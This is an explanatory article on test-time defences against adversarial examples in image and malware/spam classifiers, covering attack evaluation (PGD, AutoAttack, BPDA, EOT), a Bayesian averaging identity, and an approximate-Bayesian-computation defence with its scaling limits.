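# Test-time defences against adversarial examples in neural classifiers

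## What a test-time defence does and how it is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. Researchers first described the problem in neural networks in 2013. It is still unsolved, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks remain far less robust than human vision. A test-time defence leaves a trained classifier as it is and acts when an input arrives. It may clean the input, average several predictions for it, or refuse to label it. The usual alternative is adversarial training, which changes the classifier by training it on attacked inputs.

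### A picture, a budget and an attacker

Most of this research uses small photographs. CIFAR-10, the most common test set, contains colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as horse and deer. The classifier receives each picture as 3,072 numbers (one per pixel for each of three colours), each on a brightness scale of 255 steps. An attacker who may shift every number by at most 8 steps can usually alter a picture of a horse so that a person still sees a horse but the classifier labels it as something else, such as a deer. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes one ordinary network for reference, which correctly labels 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

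Let $x$ be the original input, before any attack, and $x'$ the observed input, which the classifier receives and which may have been attacked. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how one measures change. The $\ell_\infty$ (l-infinity) norm is the largest change to any single number, so the horse's attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change one number by half the brightness scale or all 3,072 numbers by a little over 2/255 each. Changing them all by 8/255, as the $\ell_\infty$ budget permits, gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) accordingly treats the $\ell_2$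 budget as the weaker threat, though each budget permits some changes that the other forbids.

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier labels correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share for which no change within the budget produces a wrong label. Nobody can search every possible change, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs the classifier still labels correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may later lower it. For test-time defences, later figures have often been much lower than the first.

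What the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and the details of any defence around it. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows how the system draws them but not their values. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, sometimes only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker works out the change to the input on a substitute network and then tries it on the real one.

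### How the attacker searches

A white-box attacker can compute a gradient: for each of the 3,072 numbers, how fast the classifier's loss rises as that number rises. The loss is the quantity that training pushes down. It is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, so the attacker wants to push it up. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does so in small repeated steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it at the centre of both attack and defence, with the update

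$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\right)\right).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size, and $S(x)$ the set of inputs within the budget of $x$. At each step the attacker computes the gradient at the current picture, keeps only its signs, and moves every number by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any number that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, or off the brightness scale, to within those limits. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss means descending on its negative. With the common step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a number that starts at its original value and moves the same way every time reaches its limit after four steps. The remaining steps adjust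 the numbers whose gradient signs change along the way.

The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of full size $\varepsilon$. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and a careful attacker restarts it many times. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained on attacked inputs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) note that accuracy under 40 steps of PGD is only about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack, the stronger standard test.

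AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and maximise different losses, FAB, which looks for the smallest change to the input that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradient. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

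### Cleaning, averaging, rejecting

Purification replaces $x'$ with an estimate of the original, $\hat{x}$, and passes $\hat{x}$ to the unchanged classifier. The estimate can come from an optimisation loop or from a generative model, such as a diffusion model trained to remove noise step by step. An averaging defence averages the classifier's predictions over many candidates, which may be possible originals, noisy copies of the input or, in a Bayesian neural network, different settings of the weights. A detector computes a score for the input, such as the classifier's own uncertainty, and withholds the label when the score passes a threshold. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, write this as a classifier with one extra output, "reject". A stricter threshold rejects more attacks but also more normal inputs, so a detector's result means little without the share of normal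 inputs it rejects.

Adversarial training does its work before deployment. It looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right],$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $S$ the set of changes within the budget. PGD handles the inner maximum by attacking each training picture. Ordinary training handles the outer minimum by fitting the weights to the attacked pictures. Once this is over, a prediction costs what it always did.

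The owner of a classifier can add a test-time defence without retraining anything, and the defence can respond to each particular input. But it requires more computation at every prediction. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) reports increases of up to hundreds of times in the cases it timed.

On CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, a test-time defence has to beat a robust accuracy of about 75%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports an adversarially trained network with 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. The best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard has 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports 72.03%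 robust accuracy with a smaller network. Bunzel gives 75.28% for a network called MeanSparse, but that figure is for AutoAttack alone, and RobustBench records 73.10% for the same network under an attack that accounts for its unusual internal operator. For comparison, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 has 44.04% on the same leaderboard.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and they trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images. They estimate that reaching human-level robustness by scale alone would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. Adversarially robust networks also tend to be less accurate on clean images. Across 96 of them at this perturbation budget, Bunzel finds clean accuracy 7.59 points lower on average than in ordinary networks of the same or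 a closely related design. A defence that reached 75% accuracy under attack without changing the classifier would therefore be worth having, even if it were fairly slow.

### The averaging identity

Suppose the defender has a good classifier for normal inputs, $p(y \mid x)$, but sees only $x'$. Probability theory dictates what to do. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, set it out in full. Leaving aside their extra average over the network's weights, it comes to two lines:

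$$p(y \mid x') = \int p(y \mid x)\, p(x \mid x')\, dx, \qquad p(x \mid x') \propto p(x' \mid x)\, p(x).$$

The left-hand equation gives the prediction as the average of the classifier's outputs over all possible originals, each weighted by its probability given the received input $x'$. The right-hand equation computes these weights with Bayes' rule. The weight of an original $x$ increases with how common inputs like it are, $p(x)$, and with how likely an attacker would be to turn it into exactly this $x'$, $p(x' \mid x)$.

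Suppose the classifier labels an input $x'$ "deer", and only two originals are plausible, a horse picture and a deer picture, equally common and both within the budget. Attackers push pictures away from their true class, so the defender's attack model gives the horse picture a 0.30 chance of becoming $x'$ and the deer picture a 0.02 chance. Normalising these chances gives weights of about 0.94 and 0.06. If the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.95 on the horse picture and 0.05 on the deer picture, the weighted average for "horse" is 0.89. The defender therefore changes the label from "deer" to "horse" by applying the same classifier to the plausible originals instead of $x'$.

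To apply this, the defender needs two things that an ordinary classifier lacks. One is a model of normal inputs, $p(x)$, which can be a generative model or, failing that, a stored collection of examples. The other is the attack model, $p(x' \mid x)$, the defender's probability distribution over what an attacker would turn $x$ into. Arce and colleagues list several ways to get an attack model, including Gaussian noise, PGD with randomised settings, a mixture of different attacks, and a neural network that learns to imitate attackers. Realistic attack models such as PGD are easy to run, but the defender cannot write down the probability that they would output a particular image, which is needed to compute the weights.

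Purification approximates the same equations by putting all the weight on one estimate of the original, so that $p(y \mid x') \approx p(y \mid \hat{x})$. This is sensible when one original is far more probable than the rest, but risky when a horse and a deer are both plausible. Detectors fit the equations less well because they do not return an average. A detector that rejects inputs because they look improbable uses only $p(x)$.

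The first equation in the derivation holds only if the true label depends on the original input alone, so that the attack does not change it. On CIFAR-10 this is mostly, but not always, true. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the AutoAttack pictures that their best network had misclassified, and estimated from this small study that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. One of these pictures was originally of a horse, but people no longer label it as one after the attack. Benchmarks still score against the original label, so a system with perfectly human judgement would be marked wrong on such pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance on this test near 90%, which is a better ceiling than 100%.

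The attack model poses a worse difficulty. A white-box attacker picks $x'$ by studying the system, so the true $p(x' \mid x)$ depends on the classifier's weights, and Arce and colleagues write it that way. But an attacker who knows there is a defence will study that too, including its attack model. Once the defender has chosen a distribution, the attacker has a reason to pick an $x'$ that is improbable under it. The defender therefore has to guess how an attacker will respond to the defence, even though the identity itself is a theorem.

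### Why the attack has to fit the defence

For this reason, testing a defence requires an adaptive attack, which is designed against the whole system, including the defence. Attacking the classifier alone and then passing the results through the defence only shows how the system performs against attackers who don't know about the defence.

Defences that claimed robustness have often failed against stronger attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness, and circumvented six completely and one partially. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) covers thirteen defences whose inventors had already run their own adaptive attacks, and improved attacks circumvented all thirteen. It recommends designing an attack by hand for each defence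 and treating a defence's success against older attacks as a sanity check.

Croce and colleagues stress that AutoAttack suits static classifiers and can fail to work properly on a defence that runs an optimisation for each input. RobustBench excludes networks with zero gradients, randomised networks, and networks that optimise during prediction. Many test-time defences fall under at least one of these exclusions, so there is no common ranking for them, and readers have to judge each robustness figure by the attack used to measure it.

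Tests of a defence usually go wrong because of the gradient. PGD relies on a gradient that points towards higher loss, and a defence can spoil that gradient without making the classifier any more robust. Athalye and colleagues call these obfuscated gradients. A step such as rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, or none at all. Random noise in the defence makes the gradient from one run a poor guide to the next. A long loop of computation can make the gradient vanish or explode. In each case PGD stalls and the measured robust accuracy is high, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

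There are standard repairs. For a step with no useful gradient, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Let the defence be a cleaning step $g$ in front of a classifier $f$. The attacker runs the real $g$ when computing the output, but when computing the gradient puts a similar differentiable function in its place. Because a cleaning step returns something close to its input, the simplest stand-in is the function that changes nothing, which gives

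$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

($\hat{x}$ here is the attacker's current picture, not a purifier's estimate.) The attacker cleans the picture, computes the bare classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses that gradient to alter the uncleaned picture. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to cancel out over many steps.

For randomness the repair is expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker targets the defence's average behaviour, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

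$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right],$$

where $t$ is the random transformation. In practice this means running the defence many times at every PGD step and taking the mean. A detail here trips people up. Feng and colleagues point out that the attacker should raise the loss of the average prediction. Averaging the gradients of the separate losses is a different calculation and, with the usual convex losses, a weaker attack.

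Neither repair is guaranteed to work. The do-nothing stand-in gets worse as the defence runs through more iterations, and EOT multiplies a computing time that may already be long. If a defence takes 100 times as long as the plain classifier, an attack using 100 steps with 20 random draws at each takes as long as 200,000 ordinary predictions for one picture, before counting the gradients. Testers with limited computing power use fewer steps or draws, which can make a defence look robust mainly because it is slow.

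Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of a test that has gone wrong in this way, but caution that the list may not catch every case. One-step attacks do better than PGD, or black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker. Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. A larger budget does not raise the attacker's success rate. Some attacks still fail even with no limit on the change, when the attacker could replace the horse with a picture of a ship.

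## A malware classifier that simulates its attacker

The averaging identity requires the probability that an attacker would turn each possible original into the received input, and nobody can write down that probability for a realistic attacker. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* (2020), Víctor Gallego, Roi Naveiro, Alberto Redondo, David Ríos Insua and Fabrizio Ruggeri proposed simulating the attacker instead. The defender runs the simulation many times, on many possible originals, and keeps the originals that the simulated attacks turn into something similar to the received input.

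Malware detection is one intended application. The input can be a short list of yes-or-no features of a file instead of a photograph. The attacker wants to get a malicious file past a filter, and the defender can reason from that motive. A malware author has no reason to disguise somebody else's harmless file, and will prefer a disguise that takes little effort and is likely to work.

### Modelling an attacker with unknown motives

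Earlier research on spam and fraud treated the contest between attacker and defender as a game. In Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 version, the defender trains a classifier on untouched data, the attacker finds the best attack on it, and the defender then finds the best reply to that attack. To calculate these moves, each side has to know the other's payoffs and beliefs, an assumption that game theorists call common knowledge. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) object in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that attackers in security settings try to hide this information.

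Adversarial risk analysis is their alternative. It advises the defender only and does not look for an equilibrium. The defender still assumes that the attacker picks the attack with the highest expected utility, but admits to not knowing the attacker's utilities or beliefs, and describes each of them with a probability distribution. Suppose the attacker holds a malicious input $x$ and is considering an attack $a$. Let $U_{\text{pass}}(a)$ be the attacker's utility if the altered input gets through, $U_{\text{caught}}(a)$ the utility if it doesn't, and $P(a)$ the attacker's own estimate of the chance of being caught. One draw of these quantities from the defender's distributions gives one imaginary attacker, whose best attack is

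$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; \big[\,P(a)\,U_{\text{caught}}(a) + (1-P(a))\,U_{\text{pass}}(a)\,\big].$$

The defender samples many imaginary attackers and solves this problem for each one. It estimates the probability that the real attacker would choose attack $a$ as the share of imaginary attackers that choose it.

*Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier spam filter from the same group in full detail. The spammer can add one word to a message, ideally one that is common in legitimate mail. The defender believes that the spammer gains about 5 units when spam gets through, loses about 5 when it doesn't, and loses between 0.4 and 0.6 for adding a word. The defender is also unsure how much the spammer likes taking risks. For each possible original message, the filter draws 1,000 simulated spammers.

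Suppose a spammer expects an unaltered message to be caught 90% of the time. The defender thinks the spammer puts that chance at 40% after adding the word "meeting" and 45% after adding "invoice", but is unsure of each figure by about 5 percentage points. "Meeting" is the safer word in about 76% of draws from the defender's uncertainty, and "invoice" is in nearly all the others, so the attack model gives them probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24. With common knowledge, the defender would have used only the central figures and given "meeting" a probability of 1.

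The spammer's beliefs are harder to model than the gains and costs, because they are beliefs about the defender. To estimate $P(a)$ properly, the defender should work out what the attacker thinks the filter will do. That depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects of attackers, and so on without end. Rios Insua and colleagues advise modelling further levels of belief for as long as there is information to use, then putting a deliberately vague distribution on whatever remains. In the spam filter, the defender stops early and centres the spammer's estimate on a probability of being caught calculated from the filter's own model of email.

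### From simulated attacks to a label

The spam filter combines its attack model with the averaging identity by considering every possible original message. If the spammer can add at most one word, a received message with ten of the filter's 54 words has eleven possible originals: the message itself and the ten versions with one word removed. The filter adds up their probabilities, each weighted by the chance that a spammer would have turned that original into the message received. With 1,000 simulated spammers per original, the filter must solve 11,000 small optimisation problems for one email. If the spammer could change any number of words, there would be $2^{54}$ possible originals.

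Another limitation is that the sum uses the probability of each particular message given that it is spam, $p(x \mid y)$. A simple generative classifier such as naive Bayes computes this by multiplying together a separate probability for each word. Most neural classifiers compute only $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the label given the input, so they cannot use the method.

The newer defence avoids the sum by using approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). ABC is a form of likelihood-free inference, which infers unknowns by simulating a process whose probabilities cannot be computed. For a received input $x'$, the defence works as follows.

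1. Draw a possible original $x$ from the distribution of normal inputs, for instance by picking a file at random from a stored collection that nobody has tampered with.
2. Draw a label $y$ for it from the classifier's own probabilities, $p(y \mid x)$. The label matters because the attacker's motives depend on it.
3. Draw an imaginary attacker's utilities and beliefs, solve that attacker's problem for $x$ and $y$, and apply the resulting attack. This produces a simulated attacked input $\tilde{x}'$.
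4. Reduce $\tilde{x}'$ and $x'$ to a few summary statistics each. If the distance between the two summaries is within a tolerance $\delta$, keep $x$. Otherwise throw it away.
5. Repeat until there are $N$ kept originals $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and average the classifier's predictions for them:

$$p(y \mid x') \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x_n).$$

The defender then picks the label with the lowest expected cost, which need not be the most probable one.

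The procedure keeps an original $x$ in proportion to how often step 1 produces it, multiplied by how often a simulated attack turns it into something close to $x'$. Apart from the approximation in step 4, that product is $p(x)\,p(x' \mid x)$, the weight that Bayes' rule requires. The defender only has to simulate the attacker, not calculate $p(x' \mid x)$. The classifier is unchanged and can be of any type that outputs probabilities. The defender must supply a source of clean examples, a list of possible attacks, and the distributions describing the attacker.

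When attackers alter malware and leave benign files alone, whether a file was altered is evidence about its label, even if the original is known. Step 5 ignores this evidence because the averaging identity assumes that the received input adds nothing about the label once the original is known. For example, if the classifier gives an original a 1/2 probability of being malware, and malware authors would have disguised it 80% of the time, then receiving it undisguised should lower that probability to 1/6. Averaging the classifier's probabilities still gives 1/2. Averaging the labels from step 2 over the kept draws gives 1/6, with no extra computation. The two calculations agree when the classifier is certain about every original.

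### A thousand simulated files

In a simple example, a filter can tell only whether a file looks benign or malicious. In the stored collection, 60% of files are benign and look benign, and the other 40% are malware and look malicious. The defender believes a malware author would manage to disguise a file as benign 80% of the time. The filter then receives a file that looks benign.

Out of 1,000 draws, 600 are benign files, which nobody alters, so all of them match the file that arrived. The other 400 are malware. The simulated attackers disguise 320 of these, which also match, and the defence discards the remaining 80 because they still look malicious. Of the 920 originals it keeps, 320 are malware, so the probability that the file is malware is 320/920, or about 0.35. The ordinary classifier would have given a probability of zero, because no malware in the clean collection looks benign.

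The file is still more likely to be benign than malicious. But suppose that missing malware is three times as bad as a false alarm. Letting the file through then has an expected loss of 0.35 × 3, or about 1.04 false alarms, while flagging it has an expected loss of 0.65. The defender should therefore flag this file, and any other whose probability of being malware is above one quarter.

With only one feature, this means flagging every benign-looking file, including all 600 of the harmless ones. On these numbers, that still gives a lower loss than letting them through (600 units per thousand files, against 960), but nobody would want to use such a filter. To be useful, the defence needs more features that separate the benign files from the disguised ones.

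### An experiment on spam

Naveiro and colleagues tested their spam filter on 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam, and repeated each experiment 100 times with different splits into training and test data. The simulated spammer can add one word to each spam message and does not change legitimate emails. Rios Insua and colleagues compared the results with those of an unprotected naive Bayes filter.

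| | Accuracy | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected filter, no attack | 88.6% | 19% |
| Unprotected filter, attacked | 76.1% | 50% |
| Filter with simulated spammers, attacked | 91.9% | 17.7% |

Adding a single word gets half of the spam past the unprotected filter. The protected filter misses slightly less spam under attack than the unprotected one does without any attack. The protected filter sums over the possible originals directly, so these figures are evidence for simulating the attacker, but not for the keep-or-discard step in ABC.

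### How many draws, and how close a match

The number of kept originals, $N$, controls the random error in the estimate. In the thousand-file example, the true probability of malware is 0.35 and the defender flags anything above 0.25. With 20 kept originals, the standard error is about 0.11, so the estimate will quite often be too low to flag the file. With 500, the standard error is about 0.02, and this will almost never happen.

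Naveiro and colleagues measured the effect of sampling in their spam filter by having it examine only a random part of the possible originals.

| Sample size, relative to the number of possible originals | Accuracy | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no sampling) | 91.9% | 17.7% |
| 75% | 91.2% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 19.9% |
| 25% | 88.5% | 26.0% |
| 10% | 84.1% | 37.0% |

Using half the originals works nearly as well as using all of them. With fewer than half, almost all the added errors are missed spam. This is probably because the filter calls a message spam only if the estimated evidence exceeds the threshold by two standard deviations. Small samples give noisy estimates, which seldom exceed the threshold by that much, so the filter lets more mail through. A designer more worried about missed spam could put the margin below the threshold instead, so that uncertain messages count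 as spam.

The tolerance $\delta$ controls a different error. Suppose the summary of a file consists of 12 yes-or-no features, and the distance between two files is the number of features on which they differ. A tolerance of zero keeps only exact matches, one pattern out of 4,096. A tolerance of one admits 13 patterns, and a tolerance of two admits 79. A loose tolerance fills the sample quickly, but with originals that no attacker would have turned into the received file. At a tolerance of twelve, the defence keeps every draw and gives every file the same answer, the average prediction over the whole collection. Tightening the tolerance reduces this bias but leaves fewer originals for the same amount of computing, which increases the random error. If one draw in a thousand survives, labelling one file with 500 kept originals takes half a million simulated attacks.

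Comparing files on a few summary features produces far more matches than comparing them on the full list, but it ignores any difference in the features left out. The problem gets much worse as inputs grow. *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, therefore describes ABC as an initial procedure and, for large problems, turns to a method that works during training.

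### When the attack model is wrong

In the main spam experiment, Naveiro and colleagues centred the defender's distributions on the simulated spammer's true values, so the defender was uncertain about the attacker but right on average. The experiment therefore shows that the method can undo an attack when the defender has described that kind of attack well. A real defender doesn't know the true values, so can't centre the distributions on them.

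In the thousand-file example, the defender should flag benign-looking files if malware authors disguise more than half of their files, and let them through otherwise. If the defender assumes 80% but the true rate is 20%, flagging the files gives a loss of 600 units, compared with 240 for letting them through. If the defender assumes 20% but the true rate is 80%, letting them through gives a loss of 960 units instead of 600. Either mistake adds 360 units of loss per thousand files. An error in the attack model does harm only if it changes the decision about a file, so a defender who assumes 80% when the true rate is 60% incurs no extra loss.

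Some direct evidence comes from two further tests of the spam filter, in which Naveiro and colleagues made the defender wrong only about how likely the spammer thinks each version of a message is to be caught.

In their first robustness test, they drew the spammer's estimates at random around the value the defender assumed, with varying spread. The filter's accuracy stayed above 89% at every setting. They acknowledged that this test might favour the filter too much, since the random errors came from the same family of distributions that the defender used. In a second test, they shifted each estimate up or down by a uniformly random amount, and accuracy stayed above 87%. For comparison, the unprotected filter has 88.6% accuracy on unattacked mail.

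They also compared the filter with a game-theoretic one that treats the assumed value as certain. The two performed about equally well when the spammer behaved nearly as assumed. As the spammer departed further from the assumption, the game-theoretic filter deteriorated and the one that allowed for uncertainty held up better. However, wide distributions lowered accuracy when the defender's central guess was right, so a defender has to choose how much accuracy to give up in that case for protection when the guess is wrong.

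These results are encouraging, but they cover only a small part of what could go wrong. The errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, so the results are weak evidence about a defender who consistently errs in one direction. The spammer's gains, costs and one-word limit matched the defender's assumptions. In a further experiment on three collections of email, the spammer could add two words, and the protected filter beat the unprotected one on all three (for example, 82.4% against 53.4% on one of them). But that experiment did not measure what happens when a defender prepares for one added word and the spammer adds two.

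The filter's 91.9% accuracy on attacked mail is higher than the unprotected filter's 88.6% on unattacked mail. Naveiro and colleagues explain that the simulated spammer loses so little by adding a word that spam almost never arrives unaltered. When a legitimate message looks like spam as it stands, the filter therefore assigns a low probability to its being unaltered spam, and avoids a false alarm. False alarms fall to 1.9% of legitimate mail, from about 6.8%. (Rios Insua and colleagues print the second figure as 0.680, but the accuracy they report with it is possible only if the figure should be 0.068.) Part of the filter's success thus comes from correctly predicting that the spammer will alter almost every message. If a spammer sometimes sent messages unaltered, this inference would be less reliable, though the filter might still catch many of them by considering other originals they could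 have come from.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

Adversarial risk analysis can model an attacker who studies the defence first. Rios Insua and colleagues treat a white-box attack as a sequence in which the defender chooses a defence and the attacker observes it before responding. The defender estimates the probability of each response given the chosen defence. This is hard to carry out for the ABC defence, because predicting an informed attacker's response would require the imaginary attackers in step 3 to run the ABC defence themselves, with its own imaginary attackers inside it. At some level of this nesting, the defender has to substitute a simpler guess about what attackers expect.

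The spam experiments contain such a guess. Naveiro and colleagues describe their simulated spammer as a worst case because it knows the exact value on which the defender centres its distributions for the chance of being caught. But the formula for that value counts every possible original spam message equally, whereas the finished filter weights each one by how likely a spammer would be to alter it into the message received. The spammer therefore knows only an approximation to the filter, which makes this a weaker test than an attack on the filter itself.

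The amount an attacker could gain from the remaining gap depends on how close the defender's decisions are to the threshold. In the thousand-file example, a defender who assumes a disguise rate of 40% puts the probability of malware at 0.21 and lets benign-looking files through. A malware author who finds this out can disguise all 400 pieces of malware and get them past the defender. The defender then loses 1,200 units, twice the loss from flagging the files.

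A proper adaptive attack on the spam filter would be unusually easy to run. A spammer who may add one of 54 words has at most 55 options, including changing nothing. The spammer can run every version through the complete filter, several times each to average out its random draws, and submit the one that does best. Even with two added words allowed, there are at most 1,486 versions to try. The same search would work against the ABC defence when the input is a short list of features, because it doesn't need the useful gradient that the keep-or-discard step lacks. Trying every version within the budget would measure robust accuracy almost exactly, which is out of reach for photographs. The 91.9% was measured against a spammer who behaved as the defender expected, and this search could only lower it or leave it unchanged.

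## Why approximate Bayesian computation struggles with large inputs

The ABC defence keeps a possible original only if a simulated attack turns it into something close to the received input. This happens often with a dozen yes-or-no features, but the probability falls roughly exponentially as the number of features grows, and *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* rules out the procedure for images. Statisticians have worked on the same problem since the early days of ABC in population genetics and have found several ways to reduce it, though each has drawbacks that are often more serious for a defence than for genetics research.

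### How fast matches disappear

Suppose the defender has found a good candidate, an original for which the simulated attack reproduces each feature of the received input with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The files in the malware experiment have 76 yes-or-no features, which all match with probability $0.9^{76}$, or about 3 times in 10,000. A black-and-white picture of a handwritten digit at MNIST size has 784 pixels, which all match about once in $10^{36}$ attempts. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, which all match less than once in $10^{140}$ attempts. The overall odds are even lower, because the defender must first draw a good candidate.

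Real features are not independent, which makes a full match more likely. If the 784 pixels came in groups of four that always agreed, only 196 independent values would have to match. A full match would then happen about once in a billion attempts, which is still far too rare for a defence that has to label inputs continuously.

The defender can also accept imperfect matches. Allowing 78 wrong pixels out of 784 would keep about half of the attempts from the good candidate. But the ink of a typical digit covers only about 150 pixels, so a different digit could also match within that tolerance.

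When the features are continuous, an exact match has probability zero and some tolerance is unavoidable. Fearnhead and Prangle (2010), in *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, show that for a small tolerance $\delta$

$$P(\text{accept}) \approx p(s')\,\delta^{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of summary statistics and $p(s')$ is the density of simulated summaries at the observed one. (The formula measures $\delta$ in units that absorb a constant.) Halving the tolerance therefore divides the acceptance rate by $2^d$, which is 4,096 for 12 statistics and about $8 \times 10^{22}$ for 76.

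Instead of choosing a tolerance, many users of ABC run a fixed number of simulations and keep the closest ones, say the best thousandth. Biau, Cérou and Guyader (2012), in *New Insights Into Approximate Bayesian Computation*, therefore analyse ABC as a nearest-neighbour method. Keeping the closest simulations always produces a sample, but they may still be far from the observed data. Suppose a million simulations are scattered evenly over a cube. A smaller cube that contains one of them on average has sides 32% as long as the full cube's in 12 dimensions, 83% in 76 dimensions, and 98% in 784 dimensions, where the closest simulation is hardly closer than any other.

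### What a smaller error costs

The variance of an ABC estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of kept originals. The tolerance $\delta$ adds a bias, which *The Rate of Convergence for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Barber, Voss and Webster, 2013) proves is proportional to $\delta^2$ for small tolerances. Keeping one original takes a number of simulations proportional to $\delta^{-d}$, so the whole estimate takes a number proportional to $N\delta^{-d}$.

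It is wasteful to make one error much smaller than the other. They shrink together if $\delta$ is proportional to $N^{-1/4}$, because $\delta^2$ and the random error are then both proportional to $N^{-1/2}$. Substituting this into the cost gives $N^{(d+4)/4}$, and therefore

$$\text{error} \propto \text{cost}^{-2/(d+4)}.$$

Barber and colleagues prove that no other schedule for reducing the tolerance gives a better exponent. The error of ordinary random sampling, which has no bias to remove, shrinks as $\text{cost}^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions. The table shows how much extra computing each method needs to halve its error.

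| Method | Cost multiplies by |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, any dimension | 4 |
| ABC, 2 summary statistics | 8 |
| ABC, 12 | 256 |
| ABC, 76 | about a trillion |
| ABC, 784 | about $4 \times 10^{118}$ |

Using a thousand times more computing reduces the error of ordinary sampling by a factor of 32, but reduces the error of approximate Bayesian computation with 76 summary statistics by only 16%.

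Barber and colleagues tested the formula on a problem small enough to solve exactly, estimating the probability that an unknown mean lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after two noisy observations of it. With $d = 2$, the squared error should fall as the amount of computation to the power −0.667, and the measured exponent was −0.671.

Blum (2009), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation*, derived a similar rate for estimating a whole probability density instead of an average. The best achievable mean squared error after $n$ simulations is proportional to $n^{-4/(d+5)}$, compared with $n^{-4/(d+4)}$ for an average. The extra 1 in the denominator comes from smoothing the density itself.

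These rates describe how the error in a fixed problem shrinks as computing grows, but give little indication of how large it is to begin with. The constants also depend on the dimension. Blum notes that similar theory in density estimation had turned out much more pessimistic than practice, and that a long list of summaries may vary in only a few directions. So a defence using 76 features might work acceptably at a loose tolerance, but if it doesn't, more computing will hardly improve it.

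### An unusually large unknown

ABC normally estimates a few unknowns from a lot of data. In one of Fearnhead and Prangle's examples, the data are 10,000 random draws and the unknowns are the four parameters of the distribution that produced them. A geneticist may simulate thousands of genomes to estimate a population's size and growth rate. A defence, by contrast, has to infer the original input from a single observation, so it has as many unknowns as data values.

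The difficulty with large inputs is in drawing the originals, not in the averaging at the end. The defence only needs the classifier's average prediction, and 500 properly drawn originals would estimate that as well for photographs as for short lists of features.

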